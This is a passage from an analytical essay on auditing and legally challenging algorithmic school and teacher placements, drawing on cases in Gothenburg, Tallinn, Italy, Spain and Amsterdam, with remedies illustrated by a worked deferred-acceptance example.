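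**A re-run** takes more work but catches much more. An outside team writes its own program from the published rules, since the ministry's program would repeat its own errors. The team runs the new program on the real lists and priorities and compares the results with the official placements. It also needs to check who actually took up the places, because the families in Washington bypassed the lottery.

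For candidates to check a placement, the authority has to keep all the inputs, including the random numbers and a record of any manual changes, rather than a summary. Gonczarowski and Thomas show that, in deferred acceptance, describing how one applicant's list could affect everyone's placements can take nearly as much information as all the other lists together. A ministry that deletes the lists may therefore never be able to work out what a different list would have changed.

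A re-run that started from the ministry's priorities would not have caught the clerk's error in Bruno's file. The team would have had to recalculate those priorities from his service record, and even that would fail if the record were wrong. New Orleans and Chicago have used outside audits. Boston had one too, according to Möller, and still made a similar error in 2023. A pupil's tutor found the 2020 error by comparing the pupil's grades with the official score. So every candidate should at least be able to see the data the authority used about her, however good its auditors are.

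**A committed seed** deals with lotteries. A computer usually generates random ranks from a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always gives the same ranks. To stop its staff from picking a seed that suits a friend, an office could do the following:

1. It fixes the list of applicants and publishes it with codes in place of names.
2. It chooses a long secret number and publishes a "fingerprint" of it, a code that a standard formula computes from the number. Nobody can work backwards from the fingerprint, and finding another number with the same fingerprint is practically impossible.
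3. After preference lists close, it takes a second number from a public event it can't influence, such as a national lottery draw on a date it announced beforehand.
4. It combines the two numbers into the seed by a published formula and generates the ranks.
5. After the match, it reveals the secret number. Anyone can check the fingerprint and generate the ranks again.

The public draw is needed as well as the fingerprint, because staff could otherwise try many secret numbers before publishing one. The secret number keeps the ranks confidential until the match is over. With this procedure, the British office could prove that nobody had moved a friend up the ranks.

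### Does disclosure help people game the system?

Cutoffs, lists of placements and lottery seeds come out after candidates have submitted their preferences, so they can affect only the next year's applications. Authorities sometimes worry that candidates will exploit what they learn, but this timing makes that a weak objection to most of the disclosures above.

Publishing a strategy-proof matching rule beforehand does not let candidates gain by lying about their preferences, and should make them more willing to be honest. If the rule is not strategy-proof, some candidates can gain by lying, but secrecy mostly helps those with inside knowledge. Italian teachers were already trading advice about the yielding rule on forums.

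Secrecy can also undermine the protection it is supposed to preserve. In *Robust Market Design with Opaque Announcements*, Grigoryan and Möller (2024) study authorities that describe their procedure so vaguely that the same lists could lead to more than one result. They prove that no such description, however slight the vagueness, can guarantee strategy-proofness, so a candidate who has only the description can't be sure that telling the truth is safe.

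Lottery numbers are a harder case. *Making school choice lotteries transparent* (2025) uses laboratory experiments to argue for telling pupils their numbers before they choose. When lists are short, a pupil who knows she has a bad number can avoid wasting a choice on a school she won't get into. Britain's office draws doctors' ranks only after lists close. This makes sense under its present rule, because doctors who knew they had bad ranks would put a safer choice first. It would be a poor reason for secrecy under a serial dictatorship in which doctors rank every school.

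The objection is stronger against publishing the ranking rule, because a family can gain by raising its priority even when nobody can gain by misstating preferences. If a rule gives points for living nearby, some parents will rent a flat or use someone else's address. Bansal and colleagues mention temporary changes of address in Vienna around the time of school enrolment.

Hiding the points would not do much about this, because parents can guess that living near a school helps. It would also stop honest candidates from finding errors in their own scores. Some responses to published points are welcome, such as a teacher gaining a qualification because it earns points. It is better to rely on facts that are hard to fake, such as years of service in the ministry's own records, and to check the others.

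Bansal and colleagues show that a procedure can check only the claims that could still affect placements and always give the same result as checking every claim in advance. In their simulations, this took about one check per student, 76.3 percent fewer than checking every claim. Lying about preferences or priority never helps a candidate under this procedure.

However, they assume that every check is perfect and that a candidate who makes a wrong claim loses all special priority, even if she was entitled to more than she claimed. A teacher who belongs in the top category but ticks the middle one by mistake would drop to the bottom. A real authority would need to let her correct the form.

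## Who must prove that the algorithm was wrong?

A person who challenges a decision in court usually has to prove her claim, and she loses if the evidence is inconclusive. This burden is heavy in a placement dispute. In the earlier example, Ada would have to prove that a clerk credited Bruno with years he never worked, but her own file is correct and nothing the ministry sends her mentions Bruno. The ministry has his file, everyone's preference lists and the program.

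Courts differ a good deal in how much of the burden of proof they leave with the claimant. For example, judges in Gothenburg and Tallinn treated it very differently in two disputes about school places.

### Gothenburg's school places in 2020

Gothenburg used a new program to place about 12,000 pupils for the autumn of 2020. According to the city's statement *Nya beslut om skolplaceringar i grundskolan* (Göteborgs Stad, 2020), pupils had a right to a school within about two kilometres of home up to year 3, four kilometres in years 4 to 6 and eight in years 7 to 9. The city had to measure these distances along the route a child would walk or cycle.

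The program measured them in a straight line. This matters in Gothenburg, because a wide river with few crossings runs through the city. Suppose Elsa is starting year 7 and lives on the south bank:

| School | Straight line | Walking or cycling route |
|---|---|---|
| North bank | 1.5 km | 9.5 km |
| South bank | 3 km | 3.5 km |

The south bank school is nearer along the route, and the north bank school is over the limit. Measuring in a straight line makes the north bank school nearer and puts both schools well within the limit.

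The results looked odd from the start because the share of pupils who got none of their requested schools rose from 4 to 13 percent. The city cautioned that the two years were hard to compare, since families could now list five schools instead of three. But a longer list should make it easier to get one of the schools on it, so the rule change makes the increase look worse.

The number of wrong placements is unclear. Stockholm School of Economics' *Tech seminar* (2022), an announcement of a talk by the researcher Charlotta Kronblad, puts it at over 1,000, while Sirguiado and Xie put it at nearly 450. They may be counting different things, since a pupil who lost a place to someone like Elsa could end up at the wrong school and still be within the distance limit.

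About 875 families appealed. In May the city, Göteborgs Stad, apologised and began offering new places, starting with about 70 pupils in year 4, including some whose parents had not appealed. It later said it could not offer a new place to everyone who had asked to change because many schools were full.

### What the reviews found

The city then commissioned two reviews. After the internal one, Göteborgs Stad's *Skolval 2020* (2020) promised placement rules that would follow the school law more clearly. Göteborgs Stad's *Extern granskning av arbetet med skolval och skolplaceringar är klar* (2020) reports that the external reviewers found that parents, managers and politicians had put improper pressure on individual case officers. None of the placements in the reviewers' sample was wrong because of this pressure. Managers had also changed the instructions partway through, so officers had not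 treated all cases alike. The officers had no case-management system, and the reviewers saw a risk that some had changed decisions without good grounds.

In March 2021, the city's auditors reported serious failings in how the schools committee had handled the placements and gave it their most severe grade of criticism (Göteborgs Stad, *Stadsrevisionens granskning av verksamhetsåret 2020 avslutad*, 2021). For the next round, the city told parents that it measured every distance along the route to school, not in a straight line.

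### The parent who sued

Kronblad was also one of the parents, and she took the city to court. She did not have the code, so she worked out from the placements how the program must have measured distance. The court left the burden of proof on her, and she lost. In an account published by the think tank FEPS, she writes that the auditors' report confirmed what she had already found. By then it was too late for most of the children, and about 700 had to spend all of lower secondary school at the wrong school.

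Her method shows why one family's case is so hard to prove. Elsa's parents can measure the route and show that it is too long, but they can't show why she got that school. The nearer one may have been full, or the city may have made a mistake with her address. If dozens of families compare placements and straight-line distance explains every odd one, those other explanations become very unlikely. But a court that looks at one child's placement at a time has no reason to make that comparison, which is why Kronblad wants the law to allow appeals against a system as a whole.

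*When Justice Is Blind to Algorithms* (Kronblad, Essen and Mahring, 2024) uses a case study of school administration to argue that a program can become a "black box" for reasons beyond its technology. A summary of the same title from SCDI, the researchers' institute, says that public bodies contribute to this by ignoring the harm their systems do. The argument fits Gothenburg, where an official could have explained in one sentence how the program measured distance. Kronblad's view of the court is that of the losing party in the dispute, but the auditors who confirmed the fault had no such stake.

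The title of Kronblad's chapter in *Algorithmic Rule* (Vinge and Fjaestad, 2025) calls the algorithm "miscoded". It might be as accurate to say that the city failed to tell the program what the law meant by distance. Elsa's placement is the same either way, but her parents would need a programmer to prove a coding error, whereas they could prove that the instruction was wrong by obtaining a copy of it.

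### Tallinn looks at the instructions

The Tallinn Administrative Court took this second approach in case 3-23-1142, decided on 4 July 2023. The complainant argued that the city had placed pupils in schools according to what suited the schools, such as spreading pupils evenly between them, when it should have started from the child.

Nyman-Metcalf (2026) explains in *Estonia* that the court reasoned that somebody orders every IT system, sets its parameters (the criteria and values it works with) and is responsible for getting them right. If that body sets the task wrongly, the result is wrong too, and the body must correct it. The court also held that a decision must be open to review whether or not a computer made it.

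The ruling makes the claimant's job much easier, although it does not formally reverse the burden of proof. She can compare what the city set the program to do with what the law requires, and both are stated in words. The same reasoning would have applied in the Gothenburg case, since the definition of distance is a parameter.

Estonian procedure also helps. Under the rules published in Riigi Teataja, the state gazette, an administrative court must make sure on its own initiative that the important facts are established. It can gather evidence itself or order a party to produce it.

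Estonia's Supreme Court has since used a similar approach for logging permits. According to ERR News' *Estonia's top court*, a local association challenged permits that an algorithm had issued for two properties. The association won because the algorithm had not accounted for the rules for core areas of the country's green network. It only had to show that a rule covered the land and that nobody had applied it. The court added that its decision did not justify suspending all such permits.

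### One teacher in eleven legal systems

Ferrari Zumbini (2026) led a comparative study, published in the *Italian Journal of Public Law*, that put the same hypothetical case to jurists from different countries. The project used a questionnaire and a set of such cases.

In one case, a teacher called Caius finishes near the top of a recruitment ranking. An algorithm then assigns posts, satisfying the preferences of the highest-ranked teachers first. Caius gets a distant school he did not ask for, while some lower-ranked teachers get their first choice. No human takes part, and the authority refuses to give him the source code. He complains about that refusal, the unpublished criteria and the lack of a human check.

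Zußner (2026) answers this question for Austria in *Case 3*, and other contributors cover the remaining legal systems. Their answers are predictions, and few of these legal scholars had a decided case close to this one to draw on.

| Legal system | Access to code | Reasons or criteria | Human review | Annulment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | No right to it | Court must justify the result itself | Not needed if a valid statute allows automation | Yes, if the court cannot explain the result |
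| China | Unlikely in full | Probably | Court may support it | Not necessarily |
| Estonia | Already public | Authority answers for the parameters | Not discussed separately | Depends on the facts |
| EU, for its own staff | Partial access or an explanation | Yes | Yes | Yes, for lack of reasons |
| France | Yes | Yes, including weights | Not needed if other safeguards are met | Not for lack of a human check alone |
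| Germany | Information about the process, not clearly the code | On request | Yes, because assignment involves judgement | Yes, but Caius may still not get the post |
| Italy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if no law allowed automation and no official took part |
| Netherlands | If he asks in time and needs it for his appeal | Yes | Yes, once he objects | Probably |
| Spain | Yes | Not discussed | Not discussed | Not discussed |
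| United Kingdom | Probably, by court order | Authority should explain the difference in treatment | No fixed right | Uncertain |
| United States | Unlikely | Bias audits, in New York City only | Unlikely | Unlikely |

della Cananea (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Administrative Powers and Safeguards*, compares the answers and concludes that Caius can generally get the code. That seems generous, since only Estonia, France, Italy and Spain give a fairly clear yes. De Bellis (2026), in *Automated Administrative Restrictive Decisions*, compares answers to other cases in the study and finds marked differences over source code, alongside a general trend towards human oversight and fuller reasons.

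Even Estonia may disclose less than it seems to. Nyman-Metcalf writes that Caius could download the code with his digital identity card. But in her chapter on Estonia, she describes the public repository as a store of reusable AI components, which might not include a city's placement program.

### What Caius would actually have to show

Several contributors infer from the facts that something went wrong. Gordon Anthony, who answers for the United Kingdom, thinks the better results of lower-ranked applicants suggest an error. The Dutch contributors say the decision appears unreasonable.

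The facts do not quite prove this. The algorithm in the example is a serial dictatorship, and a lower-ranked teacher can properly get her first choice if Caius never listed that school. He has been wronged only if someone ranked below him holds a school that he did list. The authority could check this from its records in a few minutes without releasing any code. Caius should ask for this check first, whatever country he is in.

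Under German law, Caius would bring a competitor's suit against the teacher who got his preferred post. The court would annul that teacher's assignment, because full automation is not allowed where an authority has to use its judgement. But to get the post himself, Caius would have to prove that the other teacher was less suitable. The court cannot replace the authority's assessment with its own, so it would most likely order a new decision made without the algorithm. The authority could then give better reasons for the same result.

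Austria comes closer to solving the problem, although it gives Caius no right to the code. Zußner explains that an administrative court must decide the matter again and may not simply adopt the algorithm's result. It must set out the facts and explain why they lead to this result for this person. If it can't explain why Caius did worse than his competitors, the decision is unlawful and the court replaces it. An unexplained result therefore counts against the authority. A court working this way in Gothenburg would have had to explain why a school 9.5 kilometres away was close enough for Elsa, and it could not have done so.

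The United States is the least promising country for claimants. Catherine Sharkey and Caterina Barrena Hyneman cite the case of Dr Buj, who missed a psychiatry residency at Rutgers in the national match after staff had commented on her age. A federal court in New Jersey rejected her discrimination claim in 2020, partly because Rutgers did not control the matching algorithm. This reasoning is weak, since the algorithm works from the rankings that hospitals submit, and a hospital that ranks an applicant low will usually not get her. If hospitals can avoid liability because they don't control the algorithm, and the match's organisers can say they only processed the hospitals' lists, nobody has to explain the result.

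### The GDPR's rules on automated decisions

In the EU, a candidate can also use data protection law. Article 22(1) of the GDPR generally entitles her not to face a decision "based solely on automated processing, including profiling", if it has legal effects for her or affects her in a similarly significant way. A decision about where she will work or study for years would normally qualify.

Article 22(2) makes three exceptions:

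- the decision is necessary for a contract between her and the body that controls the data;
- EU or national law authorises it and lays down suitable safeguards;
- she has given explicit consent.

In the contract and consent cases, she must at least have the right to get a human to intervene, give her point of view and contest the decision. The article does not list these minimum rights for decisions that a law authorises, which include most teacher transfers and school placements, so there she depends on the safeguards in that law. Leonardo Parona, who discusses the EU's own staff under a parallel regulation, thinks Caius would win on this point because the statute in the example created the recruitment procedure and provided no safeguards.

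Article 22(4) sets stricter rules for sensitive data, such as health data. An authority can use such data in a fully automated decision only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, and it must provide safeguards in either case. This could matter to teachers who have priority because of a disability.

Under Article 15, Ada can get a copy of her own data and find out where the authority got it. If the authority made an automated decision of the kind Article 22 covers, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences for her. The right to a copy must not harm other people's rights, so she cannot simply demand Bruno's file.

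### SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet

Two rulings of the EU Court of Justice have made these articles more useful, though both concern credit scores.

In *SCHUFA* (C-634/21), decided in December 2023, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from a credit agency. The agency would not explain the score in detail and argued that only the bank had made a decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the agency would have owed the woman no explanation, and the bank could not have explained the score because it did not know how the agency had reached it.

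An authority may therefore fall under Article 22 even if an official signs off each placement. The same could be true of French courses that rarely change the order their spreadsheet produces, though a ranking of school marks differs from a credit score. Claimants still face a problem of proof, because only the authority knows how strongly an official relied on the program.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), from February 2025, concerned what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so sending her a complex formula would not be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

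The court also ruled that a company which thinks the explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's data must give that information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much she can see. National law cannot generally exclude access whenever a trade secret is at stake. Zußner's answer for Austria, that an authority can withhold code in the file to protect business secrets, does not mention this ruling and probably needs qualifying, because a judge may at least have to look at the secret part.

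The court's suggestion about different data would give a candidate something like a cutoff. Ada would learn how much more priority she would have needed to get Bari. That helps if the authority has her own data wrong, but not if she is trying to find the clerk's error, which is in Bruno's file. The second part of the ruling might help her more, because a judge can look at other people's data without passing them on to her.

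Neither ruling decides who has to prove that a placement was lawful. Article 5(2) comes closer, because it requires the body that controls the data to show that it has processed them lawfully and accurately. A parent could argue that a city must therefore be able to defend its distances. This argument will not fit every case, because a matching rule could break the school law even if the city handled everyone's data properly.

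### Spain's BOSCO ruling

Spanish claimants now have a stronger right to the code itself. The comparative study's answer for Spain relies on the case of a secondary school teacher in Catalonia who applied every year to join the panel that marks university entrance exams. The program that selected the members never picked him, and the university administration would not show him the code. In 2016 and 2017, the Catalan commission on access to information decided that the algorithm and its source code were public information.

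The Spanish Supreme Court reached a similar position for the whole country on 11 September 2025, in ruling 1119/2025. The case was about BOSCO, a government program that checks whether people qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. Civio, a non-profit that monitors public bodies, believed the program was rejecting people who were entitled to the discount, and asked for the code in 2018. The transparency council granted access to the technical specification and test results, but not the code. Two lower courts agreed that the ministry could withhold the code to protect intellectual property and security.

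The Supreme Court ordered the ministry to hand over BOSCO's source code. It reasoned that when a program determines people's rights, the public needs to be able to check that the program follows the law. It also found that copyright and security did not justify a complete refusal in this case. BOSCO applies fixed rules, so the court's reasoning easily extends to an allocation algorithm.

Anyone can use Spain's transparency law, so Civio could request the code without having had an application rejected. An organisation can therefore investigate a program before any candidate has to sue. But the dispute took seven years, long enough for a pupil to start and finish secondary school.

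### Ordering disclosure

A court that is already hearing a claim can order disclosure more quickly. Anthony expects a British court would order it for Caius. British judges do not allow "fishing expeditions", in which a claimant asks for documents in the hope of finding something, but the code is fundamental to the scheme Caius is challenging. The Dutch answer is similar, but he would have to ask in good time and, if possible, say exactly what he needs.

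It is hard for someone who doesn't yet know what went wrong to be specific. An authority can also comply without helping much. In a 2018 Dutch case about AERIUS, a program that calculates nitrogen pollution, the authority produced about 1,500 pages of input data. In Italy, by contrast, the union Gilda got code but no data.

Anthony also points out that a court might need expert reports to understand the code. If each side commissions one, the judge has to choose between two experts on a subject he may know little about.

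Disclosure works best when the claimant asks for the parameters and the instructions before the code. Kronblad needed one line of the city's specification, on how to measure distance. She needed the code only if that line was correct.

### A court expert

A judge could instead appoint a neutral expert and give them the program and everyone's data. The claimant would see the expert's conclusions but not her rivals' files, and the expert would not share a supplier's code. This is the only option here that could readily uncover the clerk's error, because the expert could check Bruno's priority against his service record and rerun the match.

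The cost of a re-run would be out of proportion for a single school place. But one re-run can provide evidence for many claims, and in Gothenburg it could have done so for all 875 families who appealed. The city's records would have been the obstacle. In a submission to the Swedish government, the city said it had made five major re-runs of the placements in spring 2020 and countless smaller ones as circumstances changed. Because the city had no case-management system, an expert might not have been able to tell which run had produced Elsa's place, or whether an official had altered it afterwards.

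An expert also answers only the question the judge asks. If the judge had asked whether the Gothenburg program worked as designed, an expert might truthfully have said yes.

### Making the authority prove it

The last option is to require the authority to show that its program follows the law, as the Consiglio di Stato did with the Italian ministry in ruling 8472/2019. The authority wrote or ordered the rules, holds the data and can run the program again, so it can produce the evidence far more easily than anyone else. If it loses whenever it can't explain a result, it also has a reason to keep proper records.

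The main objection is that claimants could win without having been wronged. A city with poor records would lose to a family whose child it had placed correctly. Twelve thousand families could also each demand a full justification, even with no reason to suspect a mistake.

A court can deal with most of this by asking the claimant to show something first. EU equality law has worked this way for decades. In 1989 the Court of Justice considered the pay system at Danfoss, a Danish company whose employees could not tell how it set their individual pay. The court held that if a pay system totally lacks transparency, and women show that they earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that it is not discriminating.

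A candidate who challenges a placement should first have to show something she can find out for herself, such as a route longer than the legal limit or a colleague with lower priority in a post she listed. Elsa's parents could do this with a map, and Caius could do it with the published list of appointments, if there is one. Families like those in Gothenburg could also point to a pattern across many placements, as the women at Danfoss did. The authority would then have to produce the rule, the parameters, the relevant data and a record of the run.

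This seems the best general rule, with a court expert when the authority's explanation is disputed. The rule would not help Ada, who has nothing to show at the first step because Carla does have higher priority for Bari.

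## What can be put right once the places are filled?

In the original match, Ada got Rome, Carla got Bari and Bruno got Milan. Ada got Rome because she ranked above Carla on Rome's list. Suppose Carla now wins her case by proving that an official put the two of them in the wrong order. Rome was her first choice, so it seems obvious that she should get it.

To find out what should have happened to everyone, the ministry has to run the match again with Rome's list corrected:

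| Round | New applications | Held after the round | Turned away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada and Bruno to Bari, Carla to Rome | Bruno in Bari, Carla in Rome | Ada |
| 2 | Ada to Rome | Bruno in Bari, Carla in Rome | Ada |
| 3 | Ada to Milan | Bruno in Bari, Carla in Rome, Ada in Milan | nobody |

All three teachers move. Bruno made no complaint, and his file contained no mistake. He lost Bari in the original match because Carla was wrongly turned away from Rome, then applied to Bari and outranked him.

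A reviewer who read only Carla's file could not have worked this out. The reviewer might suggest that Ada and Carla exchange posts, but deferred acceptance rules that out because Bruno has priority over Ada for Bari. Bruno's file alone would help even less, because everything in it is correct and Bruno is still in the wrong post.

### What each remedy does for the three teachers

| Remedy | Carla | Ada | Bruno | When it has to come |
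|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full re-run | Rome | Milan | Bari | Before people act on the results |
| Extra place in Rome | Rome | Rome | Milan, while Bari is empty | Early enough for Carla to use it |
| Moving Carla alone into Ada's post | Rome | Bari, which Carla has left | Milan | Before Ada settles in |
| Priority in the next round | Bari, then Rome if a post opens | Rome | Milan | By the next round |
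| Damages | Bari and some money | Rome | Milan | Possible years later |

The re-run is the only remedy that gives Bruno the post he should have had, and the only one that leaves Ada worse off, although she did nothing wrong.

### Running the match again

A re-run is easy to defend a few days after the results, but by September Ada may have rented a flat in Rome and moved her children to a new school. In Italy's 2016 transfer round, primary teachers started their new jobs less than five weeks after the results, so the ministry would have had to find the fault, correct it and re-run the program in that time.

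Authorities often discover errors too late. *Post-Match Error Mitigation for Deferred Acceptance* (2024) describes mistakes in the ranking lists of several New York middle and high schools that were discovered in spring 2019, after pupils had received their results. About 75,000 pupils go through the high school match in a year, and an error in one school's list can affect pupils who never applied there. In another case, French officials had to re-run a match and withdraw admissions. The paper is about how to limit the damage when an authority has published its decisions and cannot reasonably take them back.

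### Adding a place

In England, families can appeal a school placement to an independent panel. If a family wins, the school takes one more child and nobody loses a place. *School Choice with Appeals* (Cerrone, Hermstrüwer and Ortega, 2026) explains that the panel must uphold an appeal if the child would have had a place under lawful and correctly applied criteria. Otherwise, it weighs the family's reasons against the school's case for not taking another pupil. In Northern Ireland, a family can win only by showing that the school misapplied its criteria and that the child would otherwise have got in.

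English families made 14,584 primary and 37,289 secondary appeals for 2024/25. Panels upheld 17.7 percent of the primary appeals they heard and 19.9 percent of the secondary ones.

The remedy has limits. By law, an infant class can normally have no more than 30 pupils per teacher, so appeal panels apply a stricter test if another child would breach that limit. Families won only 9.7 percent of infant-class appeals, compared with 28.3 percent for other primary classes. Adding a teaching post in Rome also costs more than adding a school place, because the ministry has to pay a second salary.

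The ministry must also decide what to do with the post Carla leaves in Bari. If it does nothing, Bruno stays in Milan while a post he prefers is empty. Cerrone and colleagues found the same problem in a laboratory experiment, where adding discretionary appeals to deferred acceptance created vacancies and new cases of justified envy. The ministry could offer the Bari post to Bruno, who is next on the list for it. Then Carla, Bruno and Ada would each have a post at least as good as the one a re-run would give them, but Milan would have no teacher.

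### How the right to appeal changes preference lists

Under immediate acceptance, Ada lost Rome to Carla by listing Bari first, even though she had the highest priority for Rome. With a right to appeal for an extra place, she could have listed her true preferences and claimed Rome afterwards. Rome would have taken both women, and Bruno would have kept Bari. Compared with deferred acceptance, Ada would have had the same post, and Carla and Bruno would have had better ones.

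Cerrone and colleagues prove a similar result for any set of strict priorities. If candidates can get an extra place whenever someone with lower priority has the post they want, immediate acceptance always has an equilibrium in which nobody does worse than under deferred acceptance with truthful lists. An equilibrium is a set of preference lists in which no candidate could gain by changing only their own. However, candidates may reach a worse equilibrium instead.

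The comparison slightly favours appeals, because they add places that deferred acceptance doesn't have. If Rome had started with two posts, deferred acceptance would also have put Ada and Carla there and Bruno in Bari.

The experiment had 1,022 participants. Under immediate acceptance, appeals raised the share of truthful lists from 28 to 39 percent. When appeals corrected only priority violations, about 60 percent of the improvement in placements came before anyone had ruled on an appeal, because people had filled in their lists differently.

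Families in England already take appeals into account when they list schools. On a forum about selective schools, someone advised a parent to list an ambitious school above a safe one so that she could appeal if the ambitious school refused a place. The right to appeal should cover only schools that a family listed, as it does in England. Earlier theoretical work cited by Cerrone and colleagues found that if appeals were unrestricted, families could do best by listing no schools at first and then appealing to their favourite school with a free place.

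Extra places go only to families who ask for them, though. Research on school appeals in England has found that disadvantaged and minority pupils are less likely to get into a top-choice school by appealing.

### Moving only the person who sued

Italian labour courts have ordered the ministry to move individual teachers years after the 2016 transfers. Tribunale Bari's *Intelligenza artificiale ed onere probatorio, in materia di procedura di mobilità straordinaria* (2023) concerns a teacher of law and economics who had ranked twelve areas in Calabria. The ministry sent him to Puglia. He sued in July 2021, and in May 2023 the court ordered the ministry to assign him to the first area on his list or to one of the others in order of preference.

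The judge in Bari adopted the reasoning of a 2021 ruling from Trani. In that case, the ministry had sent a teacher to Friuli-Venezia Giulia, in the far north-east, and she wanted to return to Puglia. The Trani court ordered the ministry to move her "anche in sovrannumero", meaning even if this put the area over its normal number of staff, so nobody already working there had to leave.

Neither court worked out what a correct match would have produced. They left it to the ministry to prove its procedure was lawful, and the ministry failed. The Trani judge also noted that the ministry hadn't shown that the teacher's preferred province, where she had been working on a temporary assignment, had no posts. Her assignment was good evidence that the province needed teachers, but it doesn't prove she ranked high enough to get a permanent post there in 2016.

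The Trani judge also ruled, for that case only, that a higher score came before a first preference. The question affected everyone in phase C of the transfers. If the program had put preference first, it could have misplaced teachers all over Italy, but the order moved only the teacher who had sued.

The Consiglio di Stato's 2017 order, which made the ministry find suitable local posts for the phase B teachers, had the same limitation. This remedy makes sense when so much time has passed that a re-run would do more harm than good. But the ministry could also have used the ruling to look for other teachers in the same position, without waiting for each of them to hire a lawyer.

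### Telling the people who might lose

If a court might take away Ada's place in Rome, she should have a chance to argue against it. Perhaps Carla's evidence is wrong, or Ada has a family priority that the ministry overlooked. In the Bari case, the ministry asked the court to bring into the case the people a ruling for the claimant might harm. The claimant brought them in under two orders that the court made in July and August 2022, about a year after he had sued.

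It is hard to know whom to notify in a large match. Carla might think to notify Ada, but she would have no reason to notify Bruno, who also moves in a re-run. Nobody can know which teachers would move until someone re-runs the match, so a cautious court might want notice to reach every applicant.

Italian courts can allow notice by "public proclamation", which lets a claimant have a notice posted publicly instead of serving papers on each person. For example, the regional education office in Umbria posted the *Avviso di notifica per pubblici proclami* (2017) on its website. TAR Lazio had ordered it on 1 March 2017 in a case brought by a large group of claimants, most with technical and vocational diplomas, and the next hearing was on 16 May. The case does not seem to have concerned the 2016 transfers, but the same method would work for them.

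Such a notice can in theory reach thousands of people, but a teacher who has just started a new job is unlikely to read a regional office's legal notices. The notice also lists each claimant with their tax code, diploma and region. A colleague who found it would learn a lot about the people suing but would still have to work out whether she could lose anything.

A court could instead have an expert re-run the match, then write only to the people whose placements changed. This would cost more than a web page, but Ada and Bruno would each get a letter naming the post they might lose or gain. If the court is only considering adding a place, nobody would lose a post, so notice matters much less.

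### Waiting for the next round, or taking money

The ministry could leave everyone where they are and put Carla at the top of Rome's list next year. Amsterdam's secondary schools do something similar within a single year, though not to correct errors. Under *Procesomschrijving Kernprocedure Overstap PO VO*, which describes the city's 2022–23 admissions procedure, pupils who missed their first choice went to the top of that school's reserve list.

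Priority next year would be of some use to a teacher who already has a job, but much less to a school leaver, who would have to wait a year or start a different course. It would also pass the loss to someone else, since whoever would have got the next post in Rome would have to wait behind Carla.

Courts can award compensation later than any other remedy, and it doesn't require anyone to move. In the GPS litigation, a court awarded damages because the school year had already ended. NL Times' *Student wins lawsuit over Univ. Amsterdam for study delay* (2015) reports a case that didn't involve matching, in which a technical fault stopped a student from registering for compulsory courses on the last day. The university refused to let him register late, and he lost six months. The court awarded him almost €10,000.

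Damages are easiest to calculate when someone has lost a salary or a term of study. Carla had a job at the same pay throughout, so a court would have to decide how much to award for a year in the wrong city. Bruno suffered the same kind of loss but would probably never claim.

### Amsterdam's families ask to swap

In 2015 Amsterdam placed 7,510 pupils in secondary schools by deferred acceptance for the first time. Popular schools broke ties by lottery, and each pupil had a separate lottery number for each school. *Simulatie analyse matching en plaatsing voortgezet onderwijs Amsterdam 2015* (Gautier, de Haan and colleagues, 2015) found that 1,949 pupils had missed their first choice. Of these, 739 could have moved to a school they preferred by swapping places in pairs or larger groups, and 614 of them would have got their first choice.

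OSVO, the association of secondary schools, did not allow children to swap places, so about thirty parents took it to court. Two children in the same class could each have the place the other wanted. Nobody had made a mistake in placing them, but the ban seemed pointless to the parents.

Gautier and colleagues explain the case against swapping with three pupils and three schools, each with one place:

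| Pupil | Preference list | Lottery rank at A | Lottery rank at B | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henk | A, B, C | 3 | 2 | B |
| Piet | A, C, B | 2 | 1 | C |
| Kees | B, A, C | 1 | 3 | A |

Like Ada and Carla, Henk and Kees would both get their first choice by swapping, but Piet, who was also waiting for a place at A, had a better number there than Henk. OSVO's press release *matching van leerlingen groep 8 voor leerjaar 1 VO 2015/2016* (2015) made this objection, arguing that private swaps would ignore the reserve lists. The parents reasonably answered that Kees would give up A only in exchange for B, so banning the swap kept Piet ahead of Henk in the queue but didn't get him into A.

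OSVO also feared that swapping would lead to the "right of the strongest". A report in the newspaper Trouw that parents were offering €20,000 for a swap turned out to be based on a fake forum post. There had been real offers for places at primary schools, which had a separate admissions system. BBO Amsterdam's *Ruilen plaats basisschool is verwerpelijk* (2015), a statement by the primary school boards, mentions offers on Twitter and a classified-ads site. But OSVO could have prevented bargaining by arranging the swaps itself. Gautier and colleagues simulated such swaps to get their figures, taking the pupils in random order.

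Even well-run swaps would not have helped the pupils who fared worst, the roughly 64 who had run out of schools on their lists and received a place at random. Their schools still had free places, so these pupils had nothing to offer in an exchange.

The best argument against swapping is that it gives families a reason to misstate their preferences the next year. Suppose Piet knows that OSVO will allow swaps and lists B second, although he prefers C. He then wins B from Henk, who goes to C. Kees still has A and wants B, so Piet trades with him and gets A, his first choice. If enough families list popular schools just to trade them, OSVO can no longer honestly advise families to list their true preferences. Piet also takes a risk, because if the trade fails he must stay at B, his least favourite school.

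The parents tried to get round this by asking the court to treat 2015 as a trial year and ban swaps only from 2016. The pupils had already submitted their lists, so swaps could no longer affect what they put on them. The judge refused. He thought that swaps would harm pupils who were higher on the waiting lists, and that allowing them once would make the system unusable in later years. The rules had also been clear in advance.

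The judge seems to have been right about later years, since parents in 2016 would have had little reason to believe the exception would never happen again. Groep bezorgde ouders' *Geen loting, maar aangepaste matching voor middelbare scholen in Amsterdam* (2015), a paper by a group of worried parents, accepts that he understood the reason for the ban, but adds that the reason is hard to explain to parents and pupils.

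*Reducing the role of random numbers in matching algorithms for school admission* (2016), from a physics institute in Amsterdam, proposed matching methods that include exchanges between pairs of pupils. On average, these methods gave pupils schools higher on their own lists than deferred acceptance did. But that average means less if pupils change their lists because an exchange is possible. New York uses exchanges in a more limited way, processing successful appeals with a variant of top trading cycles.

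### Changing the lottery instead

Amsterdam could remove most of the demand for swaps by giving each pupil a single lottery number for all schools. Without other priorities, this makes the match a serial dictatorship, which leaves no swaps that both pupils would want. Gautier and colleagues ran both versions 1,000 times on the 2015 lists:

| Average result | Separate numbers | One number |
|---|---|---|
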